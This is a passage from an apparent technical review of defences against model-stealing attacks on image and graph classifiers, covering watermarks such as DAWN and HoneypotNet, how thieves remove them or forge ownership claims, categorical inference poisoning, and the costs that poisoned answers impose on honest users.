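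The owner therefore has to measure the match rate on independent models, trained for the same task without any of the victim's answers. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this for four existing marks on CIFAR-10. Unmarked models matched them at rates of 17.5%, 10.0%, 1.5% and 1.0%, although the number of classes was the same each time. The owner should also use several independent models, because similar trigger inputs tend to match or fail together, which makes a high count more likely than the formula predicts. An owner who can choose the marked classes can lower the rate. In *DeepTracer* (2025), choosing them carefully rather than at random reduced matches on innocent models by 4.4% and increased matches on stolen ones by 9.4%.

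The judge must then set a threshold for the share of planted labels a model has to match to count as a copy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe three ways to set it. Suppose three independent models match 5%, 8% and 12% of the planted labels, and three known copies match 60%, 75% and 90%. A threshold at the highest independent rate, 12%, catches most thieves but can also wrongly flag an unusual independent model. A threshold at the lowest copy rate, 60%, protects independent models but lets a thief escape by weakening the mark slightly. The average of all six rates, about 42%, is a compromise that Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider the most sensible choice in practice.

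### HoneypotNet

DAWN's mark is a set of separate exceptions, one for each planted photograph. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead plants a general weakness. Its trigger is a small square of pixels that makes a copy assign almost any image to one target class. The attacker chooses the images and never includes this square, so the owner has to train the copy to respond to it through answers to ordinary images.

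This is possible because image classifiers have natural weak spots. A fixed pattern, added to many images, can push most of them towards the same class, even if the training data didn't contain the pattern. Such patterns often work on several networks. Wang, Gu and colleagues adjust the victim model's outputs so that a network trained on them develops a weak spot that the owner already knows.

They replace the victim's last layer with a new one, the honeypot layer H, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. To train it, they use a small stand-in for the attacker's surrogate and 5,000 public images. They repeat three steps 30 times:

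1. They train the stand-in on the honeypot layer's answers, as an attacker would.
2. They adjust the pixels of the square δ so that the stand-in assigns images containing it to the target class t.
3. They adjust the honeypot layer to reduce

L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), t)

Here F(x) is the original victim's answer, x + δ is the image with the square added, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term keeps ordinary answers close to the original ones, and the second links the square to the target class. The next round trains the stand-in on the new answers, which shows whether the weakness passes to a copy. The procedure doesn't require the victim's training data, and the finished layer adds no computation per query.

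Wang, Gu and colleagues tested the method on four image classifiers against five attacks, each with 30,000 ImageNet queries. The square made the copies choose the target class for 57.0% to 92.4% of images. The table shows the results for KnockoffNets.

| Victim | Copy's accuracy, undefended | Copy's accuracy, HoneypotNet | Images that the square sends to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% |
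| CIFAR-100 | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.7% |
| 200 bird species | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% |
| Objects in 256 classes | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% |

The mark also survived when the attacker used only labels. Copies made with Black-Box Dissector assigned between 79% and 92% of images with the square to the target class. The rate varied more with the attacker's choice of network, from 51.7% to 97.2% among five architectures for the CIFAR-10 victim.

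To verify ownership, the owner adds the square to images from other classes and checks whether the suspect model assigns more than, for example, 10% of them to the target class. Copies of the undefended victims assigned at most about 2% to it. When the square was larger than 6 × 6 pixels, the original CIFAR-10 victim also began to respond to it, although that network had never learned from the honeypot layer. Unrelated models might respond too, so here too the owner has to test the trigger on independent models.

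Wang, Gu and colleagues also present the square as a weapon the owner can use to make the copy fail. This threatens the thief's reputation, but the thief's customers send images without the square, so they still get useful answers. The honeypot layer also learns to respond to the square, so anyone who discovered the pattern could presumably use it against the owner's service.

### Removing a mark

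A thief can remove DAWN's mark by copying the copy. The thief uses the first surrogate to label new images and trains a second network on those labels. The planted exceptions belong to particular photographs that are not among the new images, so the second network never learns them. Alternatively, the thief can fine-tune the first surrogate, which means continuing its training on the newly labelled images until it forgets the exceptions. Szyller and colleagues tested both with 100,000 new ImageNet images:

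| | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Planted labels repeated, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, 256 classes | Planted labels repeated, 256 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 88.4% | 100.0% | 72.0% | 93.5% |
| Second copy | 84.9% | 11.9% | 71.0% | 9.7% |
| First copy after fine-tuning | 84.9% | 16.8% | 70.8% | 22.6% |

None of the altered models would have passed the judge's test, and they lost at most 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. Attackers with few images lost more accuracy. The second copy of the digit classifier was 49.1% accurate, compared with 71.1% for the first. Szyller and colleagues conclude that DAWN cannot protect a model from attackers with unlimited natural images.

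A thief without new images could still relabel the old ones by splitting the stored pairs into two halves, training a network on each half and using each network to label the other half's images. Neither network would have been trained on the planted labels it replaces, so most of these would probably revert to ordinary labels. But each network would learn from only half the data, so it would make more mistakes of its own.

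Pruning, which sets some of the network's weights to zero, had mixed results. With half of its weights removed, the large CIFAR-10 copy still repeated 81.2% of the planted labels. Removing three quarters erased the mark but reduced accuracy to 36.7%. One result contradicts Szyller and colleagues' conclusion that pruning makes a copy useless before it removes the mark. With half of its weights removed, the large road-sign copy kept an accuracy of 97.4%, but its matches with the planted labels fell from 72.5% to 33.3%. A test that requires more than half of the labels to match would miss this copy. A lower threshold based on measured rates might have caught it, since an unrelated model would match only about 2% under their assumption for 43 classes.

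HoneypotNet's mark survived a pruning method designed to find and remove backdoors, even when the attacker had 1,000 clean images. This may be because the weakness is part of how the copy classifies ordinary images, so no small group of weights is responsible for it. The same property might help the mark pass to a second copy. The requirements for a useful mark in *T2S* (2026) include surviving a second extraction, pruning, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely.

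Attackers can also design a removal method for a particular kind of mark. Xiao and colleagues studied marks that the owner trains into the victim by adding a pattern to ordinary images and changing their labels. Two of these marks passed to copies almost completely, because the victim processed the marked images much like ordinary ones. To remove these marks, they strongly altered some images, gave them random labels and fine-tuned the model on both the altered and ordinary images. In one marked CIFAR-10 victim, this reduced matches from 99.9% to 8.8% and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

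Xiao and colleagues then built a mark from many kinds of unrelated images, which the victim learns to place in a single class. After extraction and the same removal attack, copies in five tasks still matched the mark 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 7% to 15% for unmarked models. An owner has to retrain the victim to use this mark, whereas DAWN and HoneypotNet work with a finished model.

### False accusations

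A dishonest accuser can also produce a high match rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed how someone could use DAWN to claim a model that nobody had stolen. The accuser trains a model for the same task, chooses a secret key and calculates which wrong label DAWN would plant for each image in a set. The accuser then makes small changes to each image until their own model gives that label, registers the altered images and waits for a competitor to release a model. Such images often mislead other networks in the same way, so the competitor's independent model is likely to repeat many of the "planted" labels.

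Timestamps don't prevent this, because the accuser prepares the evidence before the competitor's model exists. The judge may check that the accuser's own model does not give the planted labels, but the accuser can retrain it to classify the altered images correctly. DAWN's protection against small changes even helps the accuser. In the tests, more than 88% of the altered images kept the originals' simplified description, and therefore their planted label.

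Liu, Zhang and colleagues succeeded with such false claims against every ownership scheme they tested. Their targets included the model behind Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports a similar weakness in three methods that identify a model by its existing behaviour instead of a planted mark.

With DAWN, the judge has to trust the accuser's claim that the trigger images came from a customer. An independent record of all queries would make it harder to invent such images afterwards, but the accuser could still open an account under another name and send the altered images through it.

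An honest owner can also accuse the wrong person. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines a test that checks a suspect model for traces of the owner's private training data. The test wrongly flagged models trained on separate data from the same distribution. It also missed a model trained on stolen data when the thief used adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points.

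### Evidence that arrives after the theft

Even a reliable mark is useful only if the owner finds the copy and can query it. Szyller and colleagues do not consider thieves who keep the copy for private use. A thief who offers the copy to the public can try to recognise the owner's test queries by comparing each incoming image with those used in the theft, and return a different label when one matches. The judge can add noise to the test images, which forces the thief to search for similar images instead of identical ones. With 100,000 stored images, this search took over seven seconds per query in one experiment, too slow for most services. But the noise also weakens the mark, so the judge can add only a little.

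The thief's accounts are harder to identify if the attack uses many of them. The copy still learns all the planted labels, but each account's trigger set contains only a few of them. For the classifier with 256 classes, Szyller and colleagues calculate that the owner could identify 35 cooperating accounts while falsifying less than 1% of the answers. At the same 27 labels per account, 500 accounts would require 13,500 planted labels in 100,000 queries, so every customer would get a wrong answer about once in seven queries.

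The threat of exposure may deter a company that wants to sell the copy openly, but it does little to deter someone who is anonymous, beyond the reach of the courts, or only wants the copy to prepare an attack on the victim. The copy also keeps working until the owner proves the theft and a court or hosting company acts. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use PPD to degrade the copy.

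## Categorical inference poisoning from query to answer

Categorical inference poisoning sorts every query into one of four groups and answers each group differently. Very unfamiliar inputs get strongly distorted answers, and less unfamiliar ones get weakly distorted answers. Difficult familiar inputs get answers that plant a mark, and all remaining inputs get the victim model's true answer. Zhang and colleagues published the method with their code in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in February 2023.

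### An attacker with few limits

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier defences for assuming that attackers lack in-distribution data and use only a narrow range of strategies. The attacker they consider has enough of this data, can send as many queries as the attack needs, and can adjust the labelled data before training on it. But this attacker has only black-box access and has to guess which answers are false.

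An attacker with unlimited queries can discard answers they don't trust. If they need 50,000 reliable answers but trust only a quarter of those they receive, they can send 200,000 queries, which at Google's minimum price in 2016 would have cost $100 instead of $25.

Under these assumptions, the owner has to answer most ID queries truthfully, since customers would otherwise have no reason to use the service. An attacker with plenty of ID photographs therefore gets mostly true answers and can probably train a good copy, but the owner can still make this copy recognisable. An attacker without such photographs is easier to stop, because the owner can falsify a large share of the answers. Zhang and colleagues use one step, PPD, to degrade the copy and another, PBD, to mark it.

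### How a query becomes an answer

The victim model first computes its logits, from which the owner calculates the energy score. The query then takes one of four routes:

```
if energy > t1:                      # out-of-distribution
    if energy > t2:                  # t2 is higher than t1
        return answer from strong PPD
    else:
        return answer from weak PPD
else:                                # in-distribution
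    if the reliability score marks the query as difficult:
        return answer from PBD
    else:
        return the true answer
```

The pseudocode follows the usual sign convention, in which a higher energy means a less familiar input. Zhang and colleagues' abstract describes these routes but omits the thresholds, the formula for the reliability score, and the calculations that produce the false answers in PPD and PBD. The pseudocode therefore shows only the order of the decisions.

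The abstract does not explain the word "categorical". It most likely refers to sorting queries into categories, since a query's category determines how the owner falsifies the answer. The abstract does not use the word in the statistical sense, where a categorical distribution is a list of class probabilities.

Four queries to the network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes illustrate the routes. In this example, the owner sets the lower energy threshold at −6 and the upper one at −3. These thresholds and the returned answers in the table are made up, but the energies and true posteriors are calculated from the logits.

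| Photograph | Logits for cat, dog, fox | Energy | True posterior | Route | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a cat | 8, 1, 0 | −8.00 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | True answer | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 |
| Blurred picture of a cat | 6.2, 6.0, 1.0 | −6.80 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.00 | PBD | 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 |
| Wolf | 3, 4, 0 | −4.33 | 0.27, 0.72, 0.01 | Weak PPD | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 |
| Lorry | 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 | −2.03 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | Strong PPD | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |

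The clear picture has a low energy and one dominant class, so the user receives the true answer. The blurred picture also has a low energy, but the network gives cat and dog nearly equal probabilities. If the reliability score marks it as difficult, the owner returns "dog" and records the exception. The wolf falls between the two energy thresholds. Its answer is still "dog", but the L1 distance from the true posterior is 0.54. The lorry lies above both thresholds, and its false answer has a different label and an L1 distance of 1.32.

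The network's confidence is 0.72 for the wolf and 0.55 for the blurred cat, so a gate based only on confidence, like the one in Adaptive Misinformation, would treat the cat as more suspicious. Energy ranks the two correctly because the cat's two highest logits are both large. But energy alone does not show that the cat is hard to classify, so the method needs a separate score for the ID queries.

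### Stronger distortion for stranger inputs

The further an input lies from the training data, the less likely it is to come from an honest customer. Using more than one energy threshold lets the owner reserve the most harmful answers for the inputs most likely to come from attackers. A single threshold would be simpler, but inputs just above it would be handled the same way as inputs far above it.

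Suppose a victim model receives 10,000 queries, and 100 of them are attackers' photographs unrelated to its task. Of the attackers' queries, 50% lie above both energy thresholds and 20% lie between the two. Of the honest queries, 1% lie above both and 4% lie between the two.

| Energy | Attackers' queries | Honest queries | Attackers' share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both thresholds | 50 | 99 | 34% |
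| Between the thresholds | 20 | 396 | 5% |
| Below both thresholds | 30 | 9,405 | 0.3% |

If the owner also used strong distortion on queries between the two thresholds, it would affect 20 more of the attackers' queries but also 396 more honest ones. Weak distortion is a compromise for these queries. Even above the higher threshold, honest queries outnumber the attackers' by two to one in this example, because attackers send only a small share of all queries.

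Weak distortion may leave the top class unchanged, as it does for the wolf, in which case it gives no protection against an attacker who trains only on labels. *D-ADD* classifies categorical inference poisoning as applicable to services that return only labels. The method can work on those services only if some of its false answers change the top class.

### Why the mark goes into difficult queries

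PBD has to work against an attacker whose queries resemble customers' queries, so it has to give its false answers to ID queries. Zhang and colleagues do not explain in their abstract why they choose the difficult ones, but the choice has several likely advantages.

False answers to difficult queries harm honest users less than false answers to easy ones. Suppose the victim model classifies 99% of easy photographs correctly but only 55% of difficult ones. Changing the labels of 100 easy photographs replaces 99 correct answers, while changing those of 100 difficult ones replaces 55. Some of the new labels may even be right by accident. Users may also be less surprised by a wrong answer for a blurred picture than for a clear one.

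A false label is also harder to detect when the query is difficult. To clean the data, an attacker may train a first surrogate and discard the pairs on which it has a high loss. If the surrogate has learned the victim's posterior for the blurred cat, the true label "cat" has a loss of −log 0.55, or 0.60, and the false label "dog" has a loss of 0.80, which is only slightly higher. For the clear cat, the same false label would have a loss of about 7.

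This concealment weakens the mark as evidence. If independent networks also call such pictures dogs 45% of the time, they will match about 45 of 100 planted labels. A copy that matches 90 would still be about nine standard deviations above that average, if the matches are independent, but matching 55 would be weak evidence of copying. The owner could plant "fox" instead, which independent networks would rarely choose for this picture, but that label's loss of 5.8 would make it easy for the attacker to find and remove.

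Ordinary-looking trigger inputs also help when the owner later queries a suspected copy. According to work by Kim and colleagues cited in *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (2023), a thief can use the energy score to recognise OOD queries and refuse to answer them, which would block an ownership test that relies on OOD images. The paper proposes verification images with energies close to those of ordinary images. For a CIFAR-100 classifier and a road-sign classifier, the energy test separated the two groups little better than chance. A mark in real in-distribution photographs should have the same advantage, although blurred or ambiguous photographs may have slightly higher energies than clear ones.

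Zhang and colleagues call the mark a backdoor. It is unclear from the abstract whether they mean a general trigger, like HoneypotNet's square, or a set of individual exceptions, like DAWN's planted labels. If PBD plants individual exceptions, the owner has to store each marked query and its false label, or be able to reconstruct both, to test a suspected copy. The owner could also use such a record to identify which account received which planted labels.

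### What each step would miss alone

PPD and PBD protect against different attackers. The table shows the outcomes to expect from how the steps work, assuming the attacker does not clean the answers.

| Steps in use | Attacker with unrelated photographs | Attacker with ID photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PPD only | Poor copy without a mark | Good copy without a mark |
| PBD only | Good copy, probably with a mark | Good copy with a mark |
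| PPD and PBD | Poor copy, probably with a mark | Good copy with a mark |

If an attacker sends 45,000 ID photographs, PPD falsifies 2,250 answers at a false positive rate of 5%. If PBD then falsifies 1% of the remaining 42,750, it plants about 430 labels. Together, the two steps alter about 6% of the training data. This is unlikely to make the copy much worse, since a large network can learn a task well despite a small share of wrong labels. But the 430 planted labels could be more than enough to mark the copy. Szyller and colleagues calculated that 109 would be enough for a CIFAR-10 classifier, although they assumed that an unrelated model would match only 10% of them.

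If an attacker instead sends 50,000 unrelated photographs and the energy test flags 70% of them as out-of-distribution, PPD falsifies 35,000 answers. The other 15,000 photographs pass as in-distribution, but many may be hard for the victim model to classify because they show none of its classes. If the reliability score marks a fifth of the 15,000 as difficult, PBD answers 3,000 queries that the energy test missed.

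The same may happen when an attacker disguises unfamiliar queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* warns that attackers can bypass query detectors by changing the distribution of their queries. For example, an attacker could use the surrogate's gradients to alter a photograph of a lorry until its energy looks normal. If the network then gives cat and dog similar probabilities, the photograph may still go to PBD. An attacker who also raised the network's confidence might avoid both steps.

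An attacker can also sort the stored pairs much as the owner does. Someone with enough ID photographs can train a first surrogate on them, use it to calculate the energy of every stored picture, and discard the unfamiliar ones. This removes most of the answers that PPD falsified. The attacker loses little, because the ID photographs are the more useful part of the collection. The planted labels remain, but the attacker could try to remove them by training a second copy on the first one's answers, which was enough to remove DAWN's mark. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report results against attackers with ID data but do not mention this kind of second extraction.

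Other researchers have combined prevention with verification. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* recommends this in general, because prevention makes copying harder and verification provides evidence after a model has been copied. The survey describes another defence from 2023, AMAO, which combines adversarial training, adaptive answers and an embedded watermark.

### What Zhang and colleagues report

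According to the abstract, Zhang and colleagues tested the method against KnockoffNets, data-free model extraction (DFME), and stronger attacks that use sufficient ID data and "deceptive data". The abstract does not define this last term, which may refer to queries that an attacker has chosen or altered to mislead the detector. Zhang and colleagues report that poisoning OOD queries substantially degraded the surrogates, that poisoning ID queries also planted backdoors in them, and that both steps can preserve utility.

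They describe the results against KnockoffNets and DFME as promising. They report that the method works well against the stronger attacks, where it does better than DAWN and deceptive perturbation. The abstract gives no figures for surrogate accuracy, lost utility or successful verification, so it does not show how large these advantages are.

What counts as a successful defence depends on the attacker's data. The defence should lower the copy's accuracy if the attacker uses unrelated photographs. Against an attacker with plenty of ID data, success may instead mean that an accurate copy reliably carries the mark. The mark would help the owner in court but would not prevent the thief from using the copy.

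Categorical inference poisoning aims to both degrade and mark copies, which gives it a natural advantage over the two named competitors, since each pursues only one of these aims. DAWN marks copies but leaves most of them as accurate as before. Deceptive perturbation, the approach behind Lee and colleagues' reverse sigmoid, degrades copies without marking them. Adaptive Misinformation would be a closer comparison for the first step because it also gives false answers to unfamiliar inputs.

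### Later tests

In *D-ADD*'s independent test under KnockoffNets, categorical inference poisoning did better than Adaptive Misinformation for all three victim models. The defense lowered the copies' accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.5 on CIFAR-100 and 69.5 on the 17 kinds of flowers. On CIFAR-10, it beat Adaptive Misinformation by less than two points, and a thief would still have had a fairly useful model.

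These attackers had no in-distribution (ID) data, so the comparison tests the method in the situation that earlier defences already addressed, not against the stronger attacker Zhang and colleagues designed it for. It also measures the copies' accuracy and does not test the mark. Independent results for attackers with plenty of ID data, and for the mark's reliability, appear to be missing.

The quality of the first step depends on how well energy ranks queries by familiarity. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this for the plain energy score in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, an earlier paper on the detector used in D-ADD. One of their measures, the AUROC, is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen attack query as less familiar than a randomly chosen honest query, so guessing gives 50%.

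| Victim's task | Honest queries | Attack queries | AUROC of the energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Test images | Clothing | 99.5% |
| Digits | Digits from another source | Clothing | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | CIFAR-100 | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar objects from another source | CIFAR-100 | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Test images | CIFAR-10 | 77.2% |
| 17 kinds of flowers | Test images | Indoor scenes | 87.6% |
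| Clothing | Test images | Digits | 71.0% |

For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the score ranks almost one in four pairs of honest and attack queries in the wrong order. As a result, an honest query can receive strong PPD while an attack query gets a true answer. Using both strong and weak distortion therefore helps less than it would with a better ranking.

These figures probably underestimate the detector that Zhang and colleagues use. *D-ADD* lists their method among those that need OOD or attack data beforehand and require the owner to retrain or fine-tune the model. Liu, Owens and colleagues found that training with outliers can improve the energy score considerably. This might explain the strong result on flowers, where a plain energy-score threshold that caught 95% of the indoor scenes also flagged 63.5% of the honest queries.

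The table below shows how *D-ADD* classifies several defences that use a detector. EDM is an earlier defence that uses several models with different decision boundaries.

| Defence | Needs OOD or attack data | Works if the service returns only labels | Needs retraining or fine-tuning | Deals with shifts in honest queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Misinformation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EDM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
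| Categorical inference poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PRADA | No | Yes | No | No |

The defence needs such data, so it is harder to install than DAWN, which an owner can place in front of a finished model. *D-ADD* also points out that a detector trained on a small or narrow set of attack queries may fail on others. For example, an owner who trains with indoor scenes cannot be sure that the detector will recognise images from an attacker's generator.

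The last column concerns honest customers whose images differ from the training data. If a customer's new camera raises the energy of every photograph by 2, an image at −7 moves to −5 and crosses the example's threshold of −6. That customer may receive distorted answers to a large share of their queries, while other customers notice nothing. Mei and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of defences that judge each query separately, because some honest queries differ more from the training data than attack queries do. However, an attacker gains nothing by using many accounts against such defences.

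Newer defences may protect better against attackers who lack ID data, although direct comparisons are rare. Cheng and colleagues did not include categorical inference poisoning when they tested MISLEADER against KnockoffNets. They compared it with EDM, both alone and combined with MeCo or ACT:

| Defence | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 85.4% | 53.0% |
| EDM | 51.3% | 68.5% | 41.2% |
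| EDM and MeCo | 46.2% | 59.2% | 35.7% |
| EDM and ACT | 45.8% | 60.2% | 34.7% |
| MISLEADER | 40.4% | 54.9% | 28.8% |

MISLEADER lowered the copy's accuracy by 30.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.3 points on CIFAR-100. For categorical inference poisoning, *D-ADD* reports reductions of 11.5 and 16.5 points. The undefended copies had similar accuracies in the two papers, but differences in the attackers' photographs, query budgets and networks could explain part of the gap. MISLEADER does not plant a mark, so an owner who wants evidence of theft would have to add one.

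## What poisoning costs honest users

Inference poisoning can give honest users a wrong label, or a correct label with a misleading probability, and it can make them wait longer for every answer. It also harms some customers more than others, because a defence that targets unfamiliar or difficult inputs falsifies more answers for people who often send them.

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), who call their theory of model stealing Model Privacy, define the utility loss of a defence as the average, over an honest user's queries, of

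ℓ(f(x), ỹ)

where f(x) is the model's true answer, ỹ is the returned one, and ℓ is a loss function that represents the user's interest. The same false answer can therefore cost two users different amounts, depending on whether they need only the label or also the probability.

### Misleading probabilities behind a correct label

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers with a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Suppose the moderators of a website use a classifier to find abusive comments. Calibrated probabilities, unlike labels alone, let them delete the clearest cases automatically and read the doubtful ones themselves, starting with those most likely to be abusive.

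Lee and colleagues' reverse sigmoid defence usually leaves the label unchanged but disrupts all of these uses. The table shows its effect on a two-class classifier, with β = 1 and γ = 0.2 as in the earlier example.

| True probability of abuse | Returned probability |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.999 | 0.70 |

All five comments are still labelled abusive, but the most certain one now ranks third. If the moderators read everything below 0.75 and delete the rest automatically, they will check this comment and delete the one at 0.90 unread. They can't undo the distortion, because a returned 0.70 could originally have been 0.999 or about 0.76.

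In Lee and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the protected classifier kept its 99% accuracy, but the probability of each class changed by 0.17 on average. Over ten classes, this adds up to about 1.7, close to the maximum possible change of 2. If the network had recognised a digit with near certainty, such a change would leave the correct class with a probability of about 0.15. Lee and colleagues argue that the distortion is largest for confident answers, where it is unlikely to affect the decision in many applications. This is reasonable for users who read only the label, but not for those who set thresholds on the probabilities.

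Mazeika and colleagues point out that a guaranteed limit on the distortion would help such users. If the absolute differences add up to at most 0.1, no single probability can be off by more than 0.05, so a returned 0.96 means at least 0.91. *Model-Guardian* offers the weaker assurance that its false answers preserve the relationships between the class probabilities and therefore the correct label. This keeps the classes in order within one answer, but the moderators also need to compare different comments.

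### Slower answers

The delay affects every customer, because the owner has to run the detector even on queries that receive true answers. It can be large, as with prediction poisoning on 256 classes, but *D-ADD* claims negligible extra latency, and *Isolation and Induction* (2023) proposes a defence meant to avoid the extra computation of earlier methods. If the owner runs a slow calculation only for suspicious queries, a thief could time the replies and discard the late ones.

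### How many false answers reach honest users

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries, of which 1% are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile queries and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, and the owner poisons the answer to every flagged query. The service then gives false answers to 9,500 of the 10,000 hostile queries and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones. Honest users receive 84% of the false answers, even though the detector classifies 95% of both kinds of query correctly.

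In general, if h is the hostile share of the queries, D the share of hostile queries that the detector catches and F the false positive rate, the honest users' share of the false answers is

(1 − h)F / ((1 − h)F + hD)

The table keeps h at 1% and D at 95%.

| False positive rate | Hostile queries poisoned | Honest queries poisoned | Honest users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
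| 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |

If only 0.1% of the queries were hostile, honest users' share at a false positive rate of 5% would rise to 98%.

Researchers often compare detectors at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution data, so the detector wrongly flags the other 5%. This makes results comparable, but the threshold is a poor setting for a real service. If the errors are independent, a customer who sends 20 photographs would have a 64% chance of getting at least one false answer.

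A stricter threshold also catches fewer attackers. Suppose the detector's scores for honest and hostile queries follow two bell curves of equal width. If the detector catches 95% of hostile queries at a 5% false positive rate, it catches only about 58% at a 0.1% rate. The owner then poisons 5,790 hostile queries and 990 honest ones, so honest users receive about 15% of the false answers instead of 9%.

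*Model-Guardian* reports that its detector catches over 97% of malicious query batches, with a false positive rate below 2%. If those rates were exactly 97% and 2%, and 1% of batches were malicious, about two thirds of the flagged batches would come from honest users.

### Averages that hide harm to a small group

A few customers with unusual images can bear a disproportionate share of the harm, and average accuracy may not reveal it. Suppose a medical classifier is 95% accurate for everyone, and 1% of the honest images come from clinics with an older camera. The detector flags 40% of these images but only 1% of the others, and every flagged image gets a wrong label. The clinics with the older camera then get wrong labels on at least 40% of their images, while average accuracy falls by at most 1.4 percentage points.

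| Images | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Newer cameras | 95% | 94.1% |
| Older cameras | 95% | 57.0% |
| All | 95% | 93.7% |

The average loss is 1.3 percentage points, but clinics with older cameras lose 38 points. If the owner's test images all come from newer cameras, the owner won't see this larger loss. The owner therefore needs to measure the false positive rate and accuracy separately for each camera, clinic or patient group, with enough images from each to do so.

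Poisoning for backdooring (PBD) can fall most heavily on customers who have difficult cases. Suppose it falsifies the answers to 1% of in-distribution queries, all from the hardest 5%. A customer who sorts the easy photographs by hand and pays for help only with that hardest 5% would receive a false answer to one query in five. DAWN selects queries with a keyed hash, which spreads its false answers roughly evenly over all customers.

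### Reading a curve of protection against utility

Owners can adjust most defences, so they learn little from a result at a single setting. For example, *Black-Box Dissector* tested Adaptive Misinformation at three strengths, which lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 victim model from 91.6% to 91.2%, 89.1% and 85.1%. The loss ranged from 0.4 percentage points at the weakest setting to 6.5 at the strongest.

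*Isolation and Induction* states the owner's goal as

minimise surrogate accuracy, subject to victim accuracy ≥ T

where T is the lowest accuracy that the owner will accept. Solving this for many values of T gives a curve. Each point is one setting, with the victim's lost accuracy on the horizontal axis and the surrogate's accuracy on the vertical one. The curve starts at the undefended surrogate, and the lower it runs, the better the protection. A comparison is fair only between points with the same loss for honest users.

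In Wu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, attackers with photographs of other objects saw their surrogate's accuracy fall by 23 points for the first percentage point of accuracy that the victim model lost to the transition matrix. The next four points lowered the surrogate's accuracy by about five points each. An owner might accept the loss of the first point and stop there.

The better defence can also depend on how much accuracy the owner is willing to give up. In the same tests, with photographs that matched the victim's classes, gradient redirection protected the CIFAR-10 victim slightly better than prediction poisoning at a loss of one point of accuracy, but much worse at a loss of five.

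The horizontal axis can hide costs too. A defence that never changes a label loses no accuracy, however badly it distorts the probabilities. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* therefore plots separate curves for the victim's error and for the distance between the true and returned probabilities. It also reports the error of the attacker's model instead of its accuracy, which can make protection look stronger. For a house-number classifier, the defence multiplied this error by up to 3.3. If the error had started at 5%, the attacker's model would still have been over 83% accurate.

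The curve also depends on the attack. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) introduces an "adversary-benignity curve", which relates honest users' utility to the adversary's stealing power for a particular pair of attack and defence. A curve that is low when the adversary trains on distorted probabilities may be much higher when the adversary keeps only the labels.

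### When the service returns only labels

When users see only labels, the owner can poison an answer only by replacing the model's label with a different one, which makes the answer wrong whenever the original label was right. If a classifier is 95% accurate and the owner replaces 10% of its labels at random, accuracy falls to about 86%.

*Attackers Can Do Better* tested two defences that changed only about 1% of the labels returned by CIFAR-10 classifiers. Grana's defence slightly altered each input before classification, while Cao and Gong's classified several points around each input and returned the most common label. In most cases, neither lowered the surrogate's performance by more than 1%.

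This is to be expected with so few errors. In a set of 45,000 stored answers, 1% is 450, and neither defence chose its errors to mislead a surrogate. Proactive defences act before or during the theft, by adding noise or changing how the victim is trained. *Attackers Can Do Better* concludes that no current proactive defence can stop label-only attacks on image classifiers. Two tests are too few to support such a broad conclusion. MISLEADER lowered the accuracy of a label-only copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by 14 points, although the copy still reached 71%.

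Poisoning can also fail with a larger share of false labels. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that classify items by their features and their links to other items, such as researchers linked by joint papers. The attacker has unlabelled data from the same source as the victim's data and can send only 100 queries. It first uses an untrained network with random weights to turn each item into a list of numbers, then sorts these lists into 100 clusters. It queries the victim model for the label of the item nearest the centre of each cluster and trains a small classifier on the answers.

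As a defence, the owner flipped each predicted label with a probability of 10%. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Victim's accuracy before flipping | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| Computer science authors | 93.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| Physics authors | 96.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Photography products | 93.0% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
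| Wikipedia articles on computing | 72.5% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

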